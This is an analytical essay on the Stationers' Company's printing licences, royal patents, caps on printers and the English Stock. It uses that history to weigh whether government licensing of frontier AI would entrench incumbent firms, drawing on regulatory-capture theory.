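# The Stationers' Company monopoly and the argument that licensing frontier AI would entrench incumbents

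## What print licences, royal patents and AI licences are

The Stationers' Company is a London guild of the book trade. Its members held a near-monopoly on printing in England for most of the time between 1557, when Queen Mary I gave the Company a royal charter, and 1695, when Parliament let the last press-licensing law lapse. The Company's officers searched shops and houses for forbidden books, and the Crown kept outsiders from the trade. Historians disagree about how far the Crown granted the monopoly in return for this policing.

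Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some large AI companies have proposed requiring a government licence to build the most capable AI systems. Critics say licences would protect incumbents, the firms already in the market, and shut out start-ups and developers who publish their models for anyone to use. The English press looks like a precedent because there, too, a government feared a new technology and controlled it partly through the people who profited from it. Does the history of the Stationers' Company support the claim that licensing frontier AI would entrench incumbents?

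A printer in 1637 needed several permissions from different people, and only some of them kept competitors out. Calling them all "licences" makes it easy to conclude too quickly that licensing frontier AI would entrench incumbents.

### The Company and its trade

The Stationers' Company began as a craft guild in 1403, when the Mayor and Aldermen of London granted a petition from the writers of legal texts, manuscript illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers to form one (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*). Its name comes from the fixed premises, or stations, where they worked instead of hawking their goods from place to place, according to Shakespeare Documented's *Worshipful Company of Stationers and Newspaper Makers*. Printers began to join after the press reached England in 1476. The Company therefore covered the whole trade, including the booksellers, who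 did much of what publishers do now, but it did not include authors.

Under the charter of 1557, nobody in England could print unless he belonged to the Company or held a grant from the Crown. By the custom of the City of London, a freeman of one company could usually take up another company's trade, but printing now became an exception. A Master and Wardens governed the members, and a Court of Assistants settled their disputes and fined the disobedient.

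### Four permissions to print

Membership let a man into the trade, but four further permissions governed whether he could run a press or print a given book. All four appear in the decree on printing that the Star Chamber (the king's councillors and judges sitting as a court) issued in July 1637. The historian John Rushworth reproduced the decree in full in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*.

Censors issued print licences. Under the Star Chamber decree of 1637, the chief justices licensed law books, the secretaries of state history and affairs of state, the Earl Marshal heraldry, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London nearly everything else. The heads of the universities licensed books for their own presses. A licence covered a single text, including its preface and dedication, and a reprint needed a new one. The censor certified in writing that the book contained nothing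 against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the state or good manners. He did not certify that the holder alone could print it. The decree lists royal patents, orders and entries in the Company's Register as grounds for the sole right to a book, but not the censor's licence.

Entry in the Register was an internal Company procedure, separate from official censorship. A member obtained the Wardens' permission to print a title and recorded it in the Company's book, and from then on no other member could print that title. The Company's clerks also called the Wardens' permission a "licence". When the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings in December 1557 for printing without one, he had broken its ordinances, not official censorship rules. The bibliographer W. W. Greg, whom Deazley cites, found that of some 1,600 entries between 1557 and 1571, about fifty recorded an official licence.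 Historians call the right created by entry "stationers' copyright". It lasted for ever, and the owner could sell it or leave it in a will, but only as the Company's rules allowed. Authors could not hold it because they were not members.

The royal patent was a grant from the Crown, unrelated to inventions, that gave one holder the sole right to print a title or a whole class of books. In the 1570s Richard Tottell held the patent for law books, and William Byrd held one for all printed music and ruled paper. A patent bound everyone, including members of the Stationers' Company. The holder did not have to be a printer. Francis Flower, a gentleman with no connection to the trade, held the patent for the standard Latin grammar and rented it out for £100 a year, according to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*.

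A master printer had the right to own and run a printing house. The right belonged to him and his business and was not tied to particular works. The 1637 decree limited the number of master printers to twenty and named them, not counting the King's and university printers. When one of the twenty died or lost his place, his successor was chosen not by the Company but by the Archbishop or the Bishop of London, together with six other members of the High Commission, the church's chief disciplinary court. A fully trained Stationer who was not among the twenty could work at another man's press and hope for a vacancy.

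To print a new book of poems in 1638, one of the twenty printers needed the Archbishop's or the Bishop's approval of the text and then an entry in the Register, which also protected the title against his rivals. If he wanted to print an almanac, the censor's opinion hardly mattered, because the Company's own joint-stock business already held the patent for almanacs.

Three of these four permissions were designed to shut out competitors. The exception was the one called a licence. A print licence did not give its holder exclusive control of a market, though a censor could still be slow or biased, and delay hurt some printers more than others. Anyone who cites the Stationers to show that licensing creates monopolies has to explain which permission created theirs.

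These permissions arrived over about eighty years, and Parliament and the Crown altered them several times afterwards.

| Year | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1557 | Royal charter | Confined printing to Company members and holders of Crown grants |
| 1559 | Elizabeth I's Injunctions | Made a church High Commission responsible for print licences |
| 1566 | Star Chamber decree | Banned printing that broke statutes, injunctions or royal patents |
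| 1586 | Star Chamber decree | Halted new presses until numbers fell; put state sanctions behind the Company's own rules |
| 1603 | English Stock | Set up the Company's joint-stock business in patented books |
| 1637 | Star Chamber decree | Required both licence and entry; named twenty master printers |
| 1643 | Parliament's ordinance | Brought licensing back two years after the abolition of the Star Chamber |
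| 1662 | Licensing Act | Put licence and entry into a statute |
| 1695 | Lapse of the Licensing Act | Ended licensing before publication |
| 1710 | Statute of Anne | Created copyright by statute, which authors could hold |

### What an AI licence would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This set changes as better models appear, so a rule for frontier AI needs a threshold of computing power, capability, spending or revenue above which it applies.

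Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the label is disputed.

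An AI licence is government permission that a developer must hold before training, deploying or releasing a covered model. It is different from the copyright licence that comes with a piece of software. According to Guha and colleagues, a licence authorises an activity that the law otherwise prohibits, and the agency that grants it applies standards and can threaten sanctions.

Guha and colleagues compare licensing with three other proposals. Disclosure requires the developer to give out information about a system, but the developer can carry on with its work. Registration puts the developer or the model on a government list, so that officials know what exists and whom to contact after an accident. Guha and colleagues compare it to ticking a box. An audit examines the system against a set of criteria. They think no American agency is currently well placed to do this, and the independence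 of outside auditors is notoriously hard to secure. Under any of these proposals, a government can learn a great deal about a model without making the developer wait for approval, as a licence does.

The labels "registration" and "licence" do not reliably describe what a rule requires. American pesticide "registration" includes a review of costs and benefits that ends in approval or refusal, so it is effectively a licence. A framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley made registration, incident reports and audits conditions of a licence. Guha and colleagues warn that onerous registration would by itself concentrate AI development in large organisations. Critics who oppose licences for the sake of small firms should probably consider how much a rule demands before considering what it is called.

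A licence to deploy a particular model most resembles the English censor's licence, since an official examines one product before the public gets it. A licence for a company to develop frontier models is closer to a master printer's place, but those were capped at twenty, while the proposals that Guha and colleagues describe set conditions for applicants without limiting how many can succeed. Neither AI licence would give its holder the sole right to make a type of product, as a royal patent did. If AI licences entrench incumbents, they will have to do so in some other way, most likely through cost.

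### Regulatory capture

Critics who make this argument usually suspect that large firms ask for regulation because they expect to profit from it. The standard source for this idea is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. This is now called regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped, in its making or its enforcement, to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

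Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry could ask the state for a cash subsidy, but that would attract newcomers, and the existing firms would have to share the money with them. Control over entry avoids this problem, so Stigler proposed as a general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will seek it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

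Retellings of Stigler tend to omit his view that politics gives small firms more influence than the market would. He showed that under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 per cent. On this account, regulation favours firms already in the industry, though not necessarily the biggest. The Stationers are a harsher case, because by 1577 no more than ten of them controlled the most lucrative books, and the printers who complained were already in the trade.

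The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss have tried to turn Stigler's sweeping thesis into one that evidence could refute. On their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the industry's, "in law or application", by the industry's own intent and action. Capture can therefore happen when a rule is made or when it is enforced. A large AI developer could capture the making of a rule by getting the threshold set where it suits the company. It could also capture the enforcement of a fair rule, if the licensing agency came to approve its models readily while delaying everyone else's. The Stationers' case begins with the making of a rule. In October 1584 the Company authorised its Wardens to spend money on procuring an Act or some other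 good authority to protect its interests, and the decree of 1586 followed, although Deazley thinks the government's alarm about religious books mattered too.

The definition depends on knowing what the public interest was. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring policy against the intent of the statute behind it. That is workable for a modern agency but awkward for Tudor England, where a decree that did exactly what its makers intended would have suppressed Catholic and Puritan books. Hardly anyone now would count that as a public benefit.

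Moss and Carpenter also distinguish between strong capture, where the regulation does the public net harm, and weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation less useful than it could be but not harmful on balance. They suspect that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured, and that strong capture is much rarer. So even good evidence that AI companies had bent a licensing law in their favour would not show whether the country was worse off with the law than without it.

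Incumbents can also gain from regulation without any regulatory capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the American rule that new drugs must be proven safe and effective. The rule may well be good for health on balance, but it is expensive to satisfy, and large established companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators can. Peltzman makes a similar argument about the banking reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer and drove many small ones out of the market. Whether licensing would entrench incumbents is therefore a separate question from whether incumbents are behind the push for it.

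The claim about motive is the harder of the two to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars accept it far too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision would be almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it got older. People have since quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured their regulator, but it proves only that one interested lawyer expected them to. A Stationers' petition, or an AI executive's testimony in favour of licences, is similar evidence. It shows what somebody wanted from the state, but other records are needed to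 show what the state then decided.

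## How a book was licensed and how the number of printers was capped

The Crown and Parliament set out their rules on printing in a royal charter, a series of decrees, an ordinance and an Act. The Star Chamber decree of July 1637 was the most detailed of these before the Civil War. Under it, a publisher had to satisfy a censor, a guild officer and a printer before he could sell any copies.

### A medical book in 1638

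A London bookseller who wanted to publish a medical treatise in 1638 probably had to pay the author. Deazley reports that in 1586 the holders of royal patents told the Privy Council that the first printer of a book commonly bore the cost of the author's "paynes", while anyone who reprinted it got the text free. The patent holders were defending their own privileges, but their point about costs is plausible. The decree in Rushworth's collection also required the bookseller to hand over two handwritten copies of the whole book.

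Medical books went to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, who could appoint others to read for them. Many of the censors were clergymen, according to Dobranski's *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica* (2012). If the censor approved a book, he signed both copies and filed one so he could tell whether anyone later changed the text. The printer had to put the approval and the censor's name at the front of the book. The decree set no deadline for an answer and gave the bookseller no way to appeal a refusal.

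The decree set no fee for the censor, though he may well have taken one. John Milton complained in 1645 that licensing brought "round fees to the Licencer". He was a hostile witness, since the Stationers had complained to the House of Commons about his own unlicensed pamphlet on divorce, and he was writing about later censors. The decree itself contains a hint of a fee. It promised that a reprint would cost the publisher nothing beyond two printed copies of the book, which would have been unnecessary if new books were licensed for free.

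The bookseller then went to Stationers' Hall, where an officer of the Company approved the book a second time and entered its title and owner in the Register. The officer had grounds to refuse if the title already belonged to another member or fell under somebody's patent. The bookseller paid the Company a fee for the entry and in return got the sole right to the title.

He then had to hire one of the twenty master printers, unless he could use the King's printers or a university's. Any master printer could turn him down, and had good reason to ask for proof of both licence and entry, because a master who printed without them was barred from printing for life. Each master had also given the Crown a £300 bond, backed by guarantors, that he would print nothing unlicensed. The finished book had to carry the names of the printer, the author and the bookseller. Before it went on sale, the printer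 delivered one copy to Stationers' Hall for Sir Thomas Bodley's library at Oxford.

Searchers could arrive at any hour while a book was being printed. They were either the Master and Wardens of the Company or two master printers whom the Archbishop or the Bishop had appointed, so in either case a printer's competitors might be inspecting his work. They could demand to see the licence, seize anything printed without one and take the offenders to the Archbishop or the Bishop. The decree also let them seize any book they suspected of attacking the Church or the government, and its wording apparently covered books that a censor had already passed.

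Haberdashers, ironmongers and other shopkeepers could not deal in books unless they had served seven years' apprenticeship to a bookseller, printer or bookbinder.

### What each law changed

Hardly any of this was in the charter of 1557, which did not require anyone to submit a book to a censor and put no limit on the number of members who could own a press. Allen, in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent*, quotes its main clauses in English. They restricted who could print and let the Master and Wardens search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller "as often as they please". The officers could burn books that broke a statute or proclamation, or keep them for the Company's use. The Company valued these clauses enough to have them confirmed more than a century later, in its *Charter of Incorporation* of 1684.

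The Star Chamber decree of 1586 limited the number of printers. Everyone who owned a press had to register it with the Master and Wardens. Nobody could use a press set up in the previous six months until deaths and departures had reduced what the decree called the "excessive multitude" of printers. The Archbishop and the Bishop of London were to decide how far the number had to fall, and they also took over the licensing of books. The decree also restricted apprentices and let the Wardens seize illegal presses and type as well as books, and have the equipment sawn up, melted or battered at a smith's forge.

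Printing was now allowed only in London and its suburbs, apart from one press at Oxford and one at Cambridge. Extracts from the decree in *Proclamation against Erroneous Books*, a collection of Tudor press laws, show that a London printer had to keep his press in an open part of the house where the Wardens could get at it. If he failed to register it, they could wreck it, and he faced a year in prison.

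The 1637 decree left these rules in force and replaced the bishops' discretion with a list of twenty named printers. Carpenters, smiths and founders now had to tell the Wardens who the customer was before building a press, forging its ironwork or casting type. Type-founding had become a separate trade since 1586, and the judges limited it to four named founders. They banned the import of books in English, required all other imported books to come through the port of London, and had the bales opened in front of a cleric and an officer of the Company. Anyone who ran a press without being an allowed printer was to be pilloried and whipped through the City.

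In July 1641 Parliament abolished the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the two courts that had enforced the decrees. In June 1643 it replaced the decrees with *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* (British History Online, 1911), which again required a licence for every book and restored entry in the Register, but did not limit the number of printers to twenty or any other figure. Parliament appointed the censors itself, and *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* (British History Online, 1911) names twelve for divinity. The ordinance also restored the search powers of the Company's officers and allowed them to break down doors.

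Even without a cap, the new censors could favour their friends. The pamphleteer William Walwyn complained in 1644 that they were churchmen who used the ordinance for their own interest, and Milton had the same Presbyterian clergy in mind when he attacked the ordinance in *Areopagitica* that year. Milton objected to approval before printing, but he accepted the part of the ordinance that preserved "every mans Copy to himselfe", which meant the Stationers' rights in their titles.

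Parliament restored the caps in 1662. The preamble to the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* declares that there was no surer way to prevent seditious printing than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses". Parliament copied most of the Act from the decree of 1637 but softened the enforcement. The Company's searchers had to bring a constable and needed a special warrant to enter the house of a peer or of anyone outside the trade. Offenders went before justices of the peace. Printers were barred from the trade for three years after a first offence and for life after a second.

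Parliament also made exceptions. One clause let the stationer John Streater carry on printing as if the Act "had never beene made". Another permitted a press at York, provided it printed no Bibles and no books belonging to the Stationers' Company or its members. The York printer could therefore print new work for local customers but could not compete for the titles that Londoners already owned.

The rewards for enforcement changed as well. Under the Star Chamber decree of 1566, half of the fine on an illegal book went to whoever had seized or reported it. In 1637, half of all forfeited goods went to the King and the High Commission disposed of the other half, except for seditious books, which were to be burned, and goods already promised to patent holders. The ordinance of 1643 kept prisoners in custody until they had compensated the searchers. Under the Act of 1662, a man who printed someone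 else's title owed 6s. 8d. for every copy, and the owner of the title could sue for half. The Act offered the owner no such share for catching an unlicensed book that infringed nobody's rights. A Stationer would therefore have earned more from time spent searching for pirated almanacs than for seditious books.

### The caps and who could lift them

Three of these measures limited the size of the trade.

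| | 1586 decree | 1637 decree | 1662 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master printers | No figure; new presses idle until the bishops thought numbers low enough | 20, all named | 20, once deaths or departures had cut the number |
| Presses | Every press registered with the Wardens | 2 each, or 3 for a past Master or Upper Warden | Same as 1637 |
| Apprentices | Limited; 1 for each university printer | 1 to 3 each, by rank in the Company | Same as 1637, with the King's printers exempt |
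| Type founders | Not mentioned | 4, all named | 4 |
| Places | London, with 1 press each at Oxford and Cambridge | Same as 1586 | London and the universities, with an exception for York |

The rule on apprentices favoured the Company's senior men. A past Master or Upper Warden could train three at a time, a member of the livery (the Company's upper rank) two, and an ordinary member one. If an apprentice ran away, his master could not replace him until the Company had permanently struck the boy's name from its books. Past Masters and Upper Wardens could also run three presses instead of two, so a printer who rose in the Company could legally build a larger business.

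In 1637 the judges declared that there should be twenty master printers "as formerly so now". Twenty was therefore probably already the accepted number, although the 1586 decree had not set one.

A place fell vacant when a printer died, quit or lost it as a punishment. The Act of 1662 let either the Archbishop or the Bishop of London fill it without the six High Commissioners whom the 1637 decree had required. Neither law had rules about the candidate's skill or how long he had waited, though the Act required a "fit person".

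These rules fixed the number of printing businesses regardless of the demand for books. If readers wanted twice as many books, the twenty printers could work longer hours or raise their prices, but nobody new could open a shop. The only flexibility was that the Archbishop or the Bishop could let a printer run extra presses for a time, on "some great and special occasion" for the public, which gave more capacity to an existing business.

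### Did the caps bind?

The best evidence that the caps kept capable people out is in the laws. In 1637 the judges blamed much of the secret printing in London on journeymen, fully trained printers who worked for wages, because so many of them could not find regular work. The judges ordered every master printer to take on at least one unemployed journeyman if the Wardens brought him one, even if his own apprentices could do all the work, but they did not let journeymen open their own shops. A Warden who refused to help a journeyman look for a job could go to prison, and so could a journeyman who turned a job down. Parliament gave the same explanation for secret printing in 1662, in nearly the same words. Slack trade, or masters who preferred cheap apprentices, might also have caused unemployment among printers. But when a government has to order businesses to hire people, it has probably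 closed off some other way for those people to earn a living, as the law plainly had here.

It is harder to say how many people the caps excluded. The petitioners who attacked the royal patents in 1577 estimated that the patents were hurting about 175 printers. That figure can't be compared with the later limit of twenty, because the petitioners were counting people and the limit applied to businesses. A printing house with two presses needed several workers, and most of the 175 may never have owned one. The petitioners also had a strong incentive to exaggerate the number.

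Some printers exceeded the caps. The decree of 1637 required the Master and Wardens to report how many presses each master printer owned, so that the Archbishop or the Bishop, sitting with other High Commissioners, could suppress the surplus, which the judges evidently expected to exist. The limits collapsed between 1641 and 1643. According to the preamble of the 1643 ordinance, very many people, including some from other trades who did not belong to the Company, had set up private presses "in corners" and could not all be caught despite every effort. Some Stationers did the same, and pirated the most profitable books of the members who enforced Parliament's orders, in revenge for being informed on.

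The librarian Karen Nipps estimates in *Cum privilegio* (2014) that far more than twenty presses, perhaps three times as many, were at work in the years just after the 1662 Act. The Act's limit of twenty applied to master printers, each of whom could own two presses or, in some cases, three, so twenty law-abiding printers could have run forty presses or more. The Act also let every existing master printer stay in business until he died or left. A surplus of printing houses in the 1660s would therefore show that the cap worked slowly, but it would not prove that anyone had broken the law. The cap did immediately stop new people from becoming master printers, and that effect matters most for a claim about incumbents.

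Publishers ignored the rules on individual books much more openly than the limit on printers. In 1585, the year before the caps began, only 13 per cent of the works entered in the Register carried a note of official approval. Only 30 works were entered in 1585–86, against a yearly average of 147 between 1576 and 1640. Nipps finds that after 1662, too, far more titles reached the market without entry in the Register than with it. Nearly 1,500 publications survive from the Act's first year. As one would expect, the limit on printers was easier to enforce, because a printing house has heavy, noisy equipment and several workers, whereas a pamphlet can circulate widely before anyone checks its licence.

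### The jump in output after 1640

Dobranski gives the number of items published in England as 625 in 1639, 848 in 1640, 2,034 in 1641 and 3,666 in 1642. Output rose nearly sixfold in three years, and the largest proportional increase came in 1641, the year Parliament abolished the Star Chamber. A critic of AI licensing could cite this rise, but it is not enough on its own to measure the effect of the caps.

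The abolition of the Star Chamber and the High Commission removed two controls on the same day, because these courts had punished both people who printed without a place among the twenty and people who printed without a censor's licence. A pamphlet against the bishops that came out in 1642 might have come from a new press, or from an established master printer who no longer feared losing his. Both pamphlets would count equally in the totals, but only the first is evidence about entry into the trade.

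People also had much more to argue about. The Long Parliament met in November 1640 and began to dismantle the King's government, and by August 1642 the country was at war. The first newsbook of parliamentary business, *The Heads of Severall Proceedings in This Present Parliament*, appeared in November 1641, and Gale, a publisher of historical archives, notes that several competitors followed within weeks. A crisis on this scale would have increased demand for print under almost any rules. The total had already risen by more than a third in 1640, before either court was abolished.

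A count of items also treats a pamphlet and a long book as equal. A large share of the new publications were pamphlets and newsbooks, some only a few pages long. One sheet of paper, folded twice, makes eight pages, so a printer who gave up a single 320-page book could use the same press time to print forty different eight-page pamphlets in the same number of copies. His output would go from one item to forty without any new press, worker or firm. To isolate the effect of entry, a historian would want to know how many sheets London printed each year and how many of them came from outside the twenty houses.

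Even in 1642, the year with the highest total, the trade was partly regulated. In January, Parliament ordered printers to obtain the author's consent and to name him. In August, it banned false or scandalous accounts of its own proceedings and gave the Stationers the right to seize the presses that produced them, but output kept climbing.

New entrants surely account for some of the increase, since Parliament complained about them in 1643. How much is unknown, and later events do not settle it, because the restored licensing system never worked well enough to serve as a comparison. Dobranski thinks nobody ever enforced it strictly. The Stationers petitioned the Commons about unlicensed books in August 1644. Three years later, Parliament's *An Ordinance against unlicensed or scandalous Pamphlets* (British History Online, 1911) opened with a complaint that seditious papers were still coming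 off the London presses every day.

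## Royal patents and the Stationers' shared monopoly

In 1637, a London printer who held one of the twenty places and had the censor's approval could still be unable to print the best-selling books, because the Crown had already granted other people exclusive patents on them.

### What a patent covered

The early patents were modest. The printer Richard Pynson had the sole right for two years to an oration by the royal secretary Richard Pace, according to a book-history blog post, *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020). Later grants covered whole classes of books, including books not yet written. Deazley summarises a list of patent holders that the printers without patents drew up in August 1577.

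| Holder in 1577 | Books that only the holder could print |
|---|---|
| Jugge, the Queen's Printer | Bibles, testaments and official documents |
| Richard Tottell | Law books |
| William Seres | Psalters, primers and prayer books |
| John Day | The ABC and the Catechism |
| James Roberts and Richard Watkins | Almanacs and prognostications |
| Thomas Marshe and Thomas Vautrollier | Various Latin schoolbooks |
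| Francis Flower | The standard Latin grammar |
| William Byrd | Music books and ruled paper |

Most of these books are dull, but they were valuable because demand for them was steady. New children needed an ABC every year, and an almanac, a calendar with astronomical tables and predictions, was useless once its year was over. The holder seldom had a living author to pay and knew roughly how many copies he would sell, while a new sermon or history might not sell at all. William Kilburne, who lobbied Parliament about Bible printing in the mid-seventeenth century, called Bibles "the most certain" of books to sell and estimated their possible profit at £10,000 a year. Ross (2024), in *Lesson 241 Assessing the Printed History of the King James Text*, quotes both Kilburne and the historian David McKitterick, who found that Cambridge University's press used its Bible profits to pay for books with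 fewer readers.

A patent cost the Crown nothing. It let the Queen choose who printed her Bibles and proclamations and reward people, such as Flower, at the expense of book buyers. It also created a small group of printers with a good deal to lose. The patent holders relied on this in a 1586 petition to the Privy Council, arguing that if anyone could print, heresy and treason would spread, "whereas if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". The Star Chamber reaffirmed the patents the next month.

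### The revolt of the poorer printers

The petitioners of 1577 said the patents would ruin them and their families, make books too expensive and lower the quality of the printing. Five years later they complained to the Privy Council again. By then the printers John Wolfe, Roger Ward, William Holmes and John Charlewood had stopped waiting for an answer and were pirating patented titles belonging to Flower, Day and Christopher Barker, who had succeeded Jugge as Queen's Printer.

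Wolfe, their unofficial leader, had been Day's apprentice but left after seven of his ten years to study printing in Germany and Italy. Back in London he claimed that "it was lawful for all men to print all lawfull bookes", whatever the Queen commanded, and went to prison in 1582 for challenging her prerogative. His claim covered only lawful books, so he was not asking for an end to censorship. He wanted to print the same ABCs and grammars that the patent holders were already selling.

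Seres, whose father had held the prayer-book patent before him, replied that the rebels wanted only private gain. He was at least partly right about Wolfe. According to the Company's records, Wolfe told Barker in May 1582 that he would join the Stationers in return for a promise of work, a £20 loan and permission to keep his five apprentices. Barker found him unreasonable, and the talks failed.

In July 1583 a commission of the Privy Council upheld the patents, but the holders agreed to do something for "the poorer sorte". In January 1584 they listed the titles they were giving up for the relief of the Company's poor. Wolfe admitted his error. In return the Company made him a member, and he received a share in Day's patent for the ABC and the Catechism, which he and his allies had been attacking.

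This bought off the most troublesome rebel and left the other printers dependent on the Company. The Master, Wardens and Assistants decided how the surrendered titles would help the poor, and the patent holders were senior members of the Company. A poor printer might get some relief or work from these titles, but he still could not publish a law book or an almanac of his own.

It did not end the piracy either. Flower sued two printers in the Star Chamber in November 1585 and another, Robert Bourne, in February 1586. Bourne answered that the patents left almost nothing to print except "ballettes and toyes", which would not keep a printer's family in bread and water. Lawyers had told him that such patents were void, and he asked for a trial at common law. Deazley thinks the lawyers may have been right, because no court had yet tested the Crown's power to make these grants. The Star Chamber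 issued its decree of 1586 four months later, and Bourne never got his trial.

### The English Stock

In May 1603 the new king, James I, apologised for Elizabeth's monopolies and suspended them until his council could examine them. In October he gave the Stationers' Company two new ones with no end date. They covered primers, psalters, metrical psalms, the ABC, the Catechism, almanacs and prognostications (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Stationers' Company v. Carnan (1775)*). Day, Seres, Roberts and Watkins had held the rights to most of these in 1577. The Company soon added some law reports, Aesop's *Fables*, a spelling book and Thomas Tusser's farming manual. The main Bible patent stayed with the King's Printer.

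The Company exploited these rights through a joint-stock business, the English Stock. Members put up the capital, the Stock paid printers to produce the books, and the shareholders divided the profit. The Stationers' Company's *Records of the English Stock* show that only Stationers could buy shares and that they bought them according to their position in the Company, so a printer or bookseller who rose in the guild could expect a larger stake in its monopoly. The yeomanry, the members below the livery, had their own class of share, which was still the subject of a proposed resolution in 1860, according to the Company's *Assorted documents*. A widow could inherit her husband's share, but she lost it if she married outside the Company.

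The best figures for the Stock's capital are late. In British History Online's *Evidences, 1883*, a witness for the Company put it at £41,000 to £42,000, divided unequally among 306 members, an average of about £135 each. He also insisted that the Company and the partners in the Stock were separate bodies. The distinction would have meant little to a Stationer in 1610, because the Company could withhold his dividend, which was at first paid quarterly, if he misbehaved.

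The Stock also set aside £200 a year for poorer members, twice the rent that Flower had drawn from a single Latin grammar a generation earlier, and could give them work. Widows sometimes printed for the Stock. The Company fined one of them, Anne Griffin, in 1636 for printing a psalter with margins so wide that nobody could bind it with other books, according to Helen Smith, a professor of English literature who spoke at a Stationers' Company event.

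The gains went mainly to members with capital and seniority, many of them booksellers. Working printers got fees, some charity and perhaps a small share. A printer who wanted to publish his own almanac could at best hope to print the Company's. People outside the Company got nothing, except the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, which had their own printing rights and which the Company paid every year to stay out of the almanac trade. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, concludes that the Stock was meant to benefit poor printers but in practice enriched and empowered the Company.

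The Stock was also very stable, lasting until 1961. Much of the membership drew a dividend from the psalms or hoped to, and so had less reason to pirate them, just as the settlement of 1583 had given Wolfe less reason to. But exclusive rights did not guarantee success. None of the Company's Latin, Irish, Ballad and Bible stocks stayed profitable for long, and neither did its Scottish patent.

### What the monopolies did to prices

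*Scintilla, or, A light broken into darke warehouses* (1641), a four-page tract that cataloguers attribute to the London bookseller Michael Sparke, contains the fullest contemporary evidence on prices. It was addressed to Parliament and aimed at the holders of seven patents and two charters. Ross reproduces long extracts.

One of Sparke's examples is the large folio Bible that churches used. During a shortage in 1629, the university printers at Cambridge, who had a grant from Henry VIII to print all kinds of books, brought out an edition at 10 shillings in unbound sheets. Sparke says the King's Printers would have charged 12 or 14 shillings without Cambridge. Instead, they put six printing houses to work at once and sold their own folio at 5 shillings. They also sold a thousand of the smaller quarto Bibles at 5 shillings, down from 9.

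On these figures, the arrival of one competitor cut the price of a church Bible by 2 to 4 shillings, or between 17 and 29 per cent. The further fall to 5 shillings is weaker evidence of how much the monopoly normally raised prices, because the King's Printers may well have been selling at a loss. Sparke thought they were trying to "overthrow the Cambridge Printing". They gave up £200 on the quartos alone, assuming they could have sold all thousand at the old price. A firm only does that if it expects to raise the price again later. The price cut did not drive out Cambridge, which produced another folio in 1638. But Cambridge could compete only because it had a royal grant, and an ordinary Stationer who tried the same thing would have been breaking the law, however well he printed.

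Sparke also describes other methods. The King's Printers had once supplied Andrew Hart, an Edinburgh bookseller, with London Bibles below the London price so that he would not print his own. Later their partners got control of the Edinburgh printing house and ruined it. They sold a Dublin bookseller the Irish stock and patent on condition that he printed only what they allowed. Sparke claims that on bound-in extras such as the *Genealogies*, the monopolists turned every £4 into £15 while ordinary retailers made almost nothing.

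Sparke was hardly a neutral witness. According to the bibliographer A. S. Herbert, whom Ross quotes, he imported large numbers of Bibles from Holland and undercut the King's Printer, Robert Barker. Barker got a warrant to seize them, and Sparke sued the men who carried it out and went on importing. His complaint in *Scintilla* that the King's Printers seized Dutch Bibles and then sold them was therefore probably about his own stock. His opinion of foreign printing may also have depended on what he was selling. The 1646 broadside *This is to certifie to all those whom it may concern*, which Sparke may have published, warned buyers about badly printed Bibles with deceitful foreign bindings.

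Still, others support parts of his account. Barnard, McKenzie and Bell write in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain Volume 4* that Company officials impounded books to sell them on. Edward Arber, the Victorian editor of the Company's registers, accepted that book prices had risen steadily even though editions had grown. He attributed this partly to the country being richer, but more to monopolies and "rigging the market". George Abbot, who as Archbishop of Canterbury was one of the chief censors of the press, complained that the holder of the Bible monopoly used bad paper and unlearned correctors and cared only for "gaine, gaine, gaine".

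Competition did not guarantee good Bibles either. Kilburne read part of Genesis in a Dutch edition imported in 1656 under a false London imprint and found thirty serious errors, including one that had Jacob put his flocks in with Laban's cattle when the correct text says he did not. There was a reasonable case for checking the text of Bibles, but the check could have applied to every printer without giving one of them the whole trade.

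This is decent evidence that the Bible patent raised prices. It is too imprecise to show how much they rose across the trade, because Sparke gives selling prices but not costs, and he picked his examples to persuade Parliament.

### Why Parliament spared the printing patents

Parliament had already passed up one chance to abolish these grants. In 1603 the judges in *Darcy v. Allen* struck down a patent for the sale of playing cards. In 1624 the Statute of Monopolies declared monopolies in general contrary to law, except for patents on new inventions, which could last up to fourteen years. Another clause exempted present and future grants "concerning printing", which were to stand as if the Act "had never been had nor made". The same clause exempted grants for gunpowder, saltpetre and cannon.

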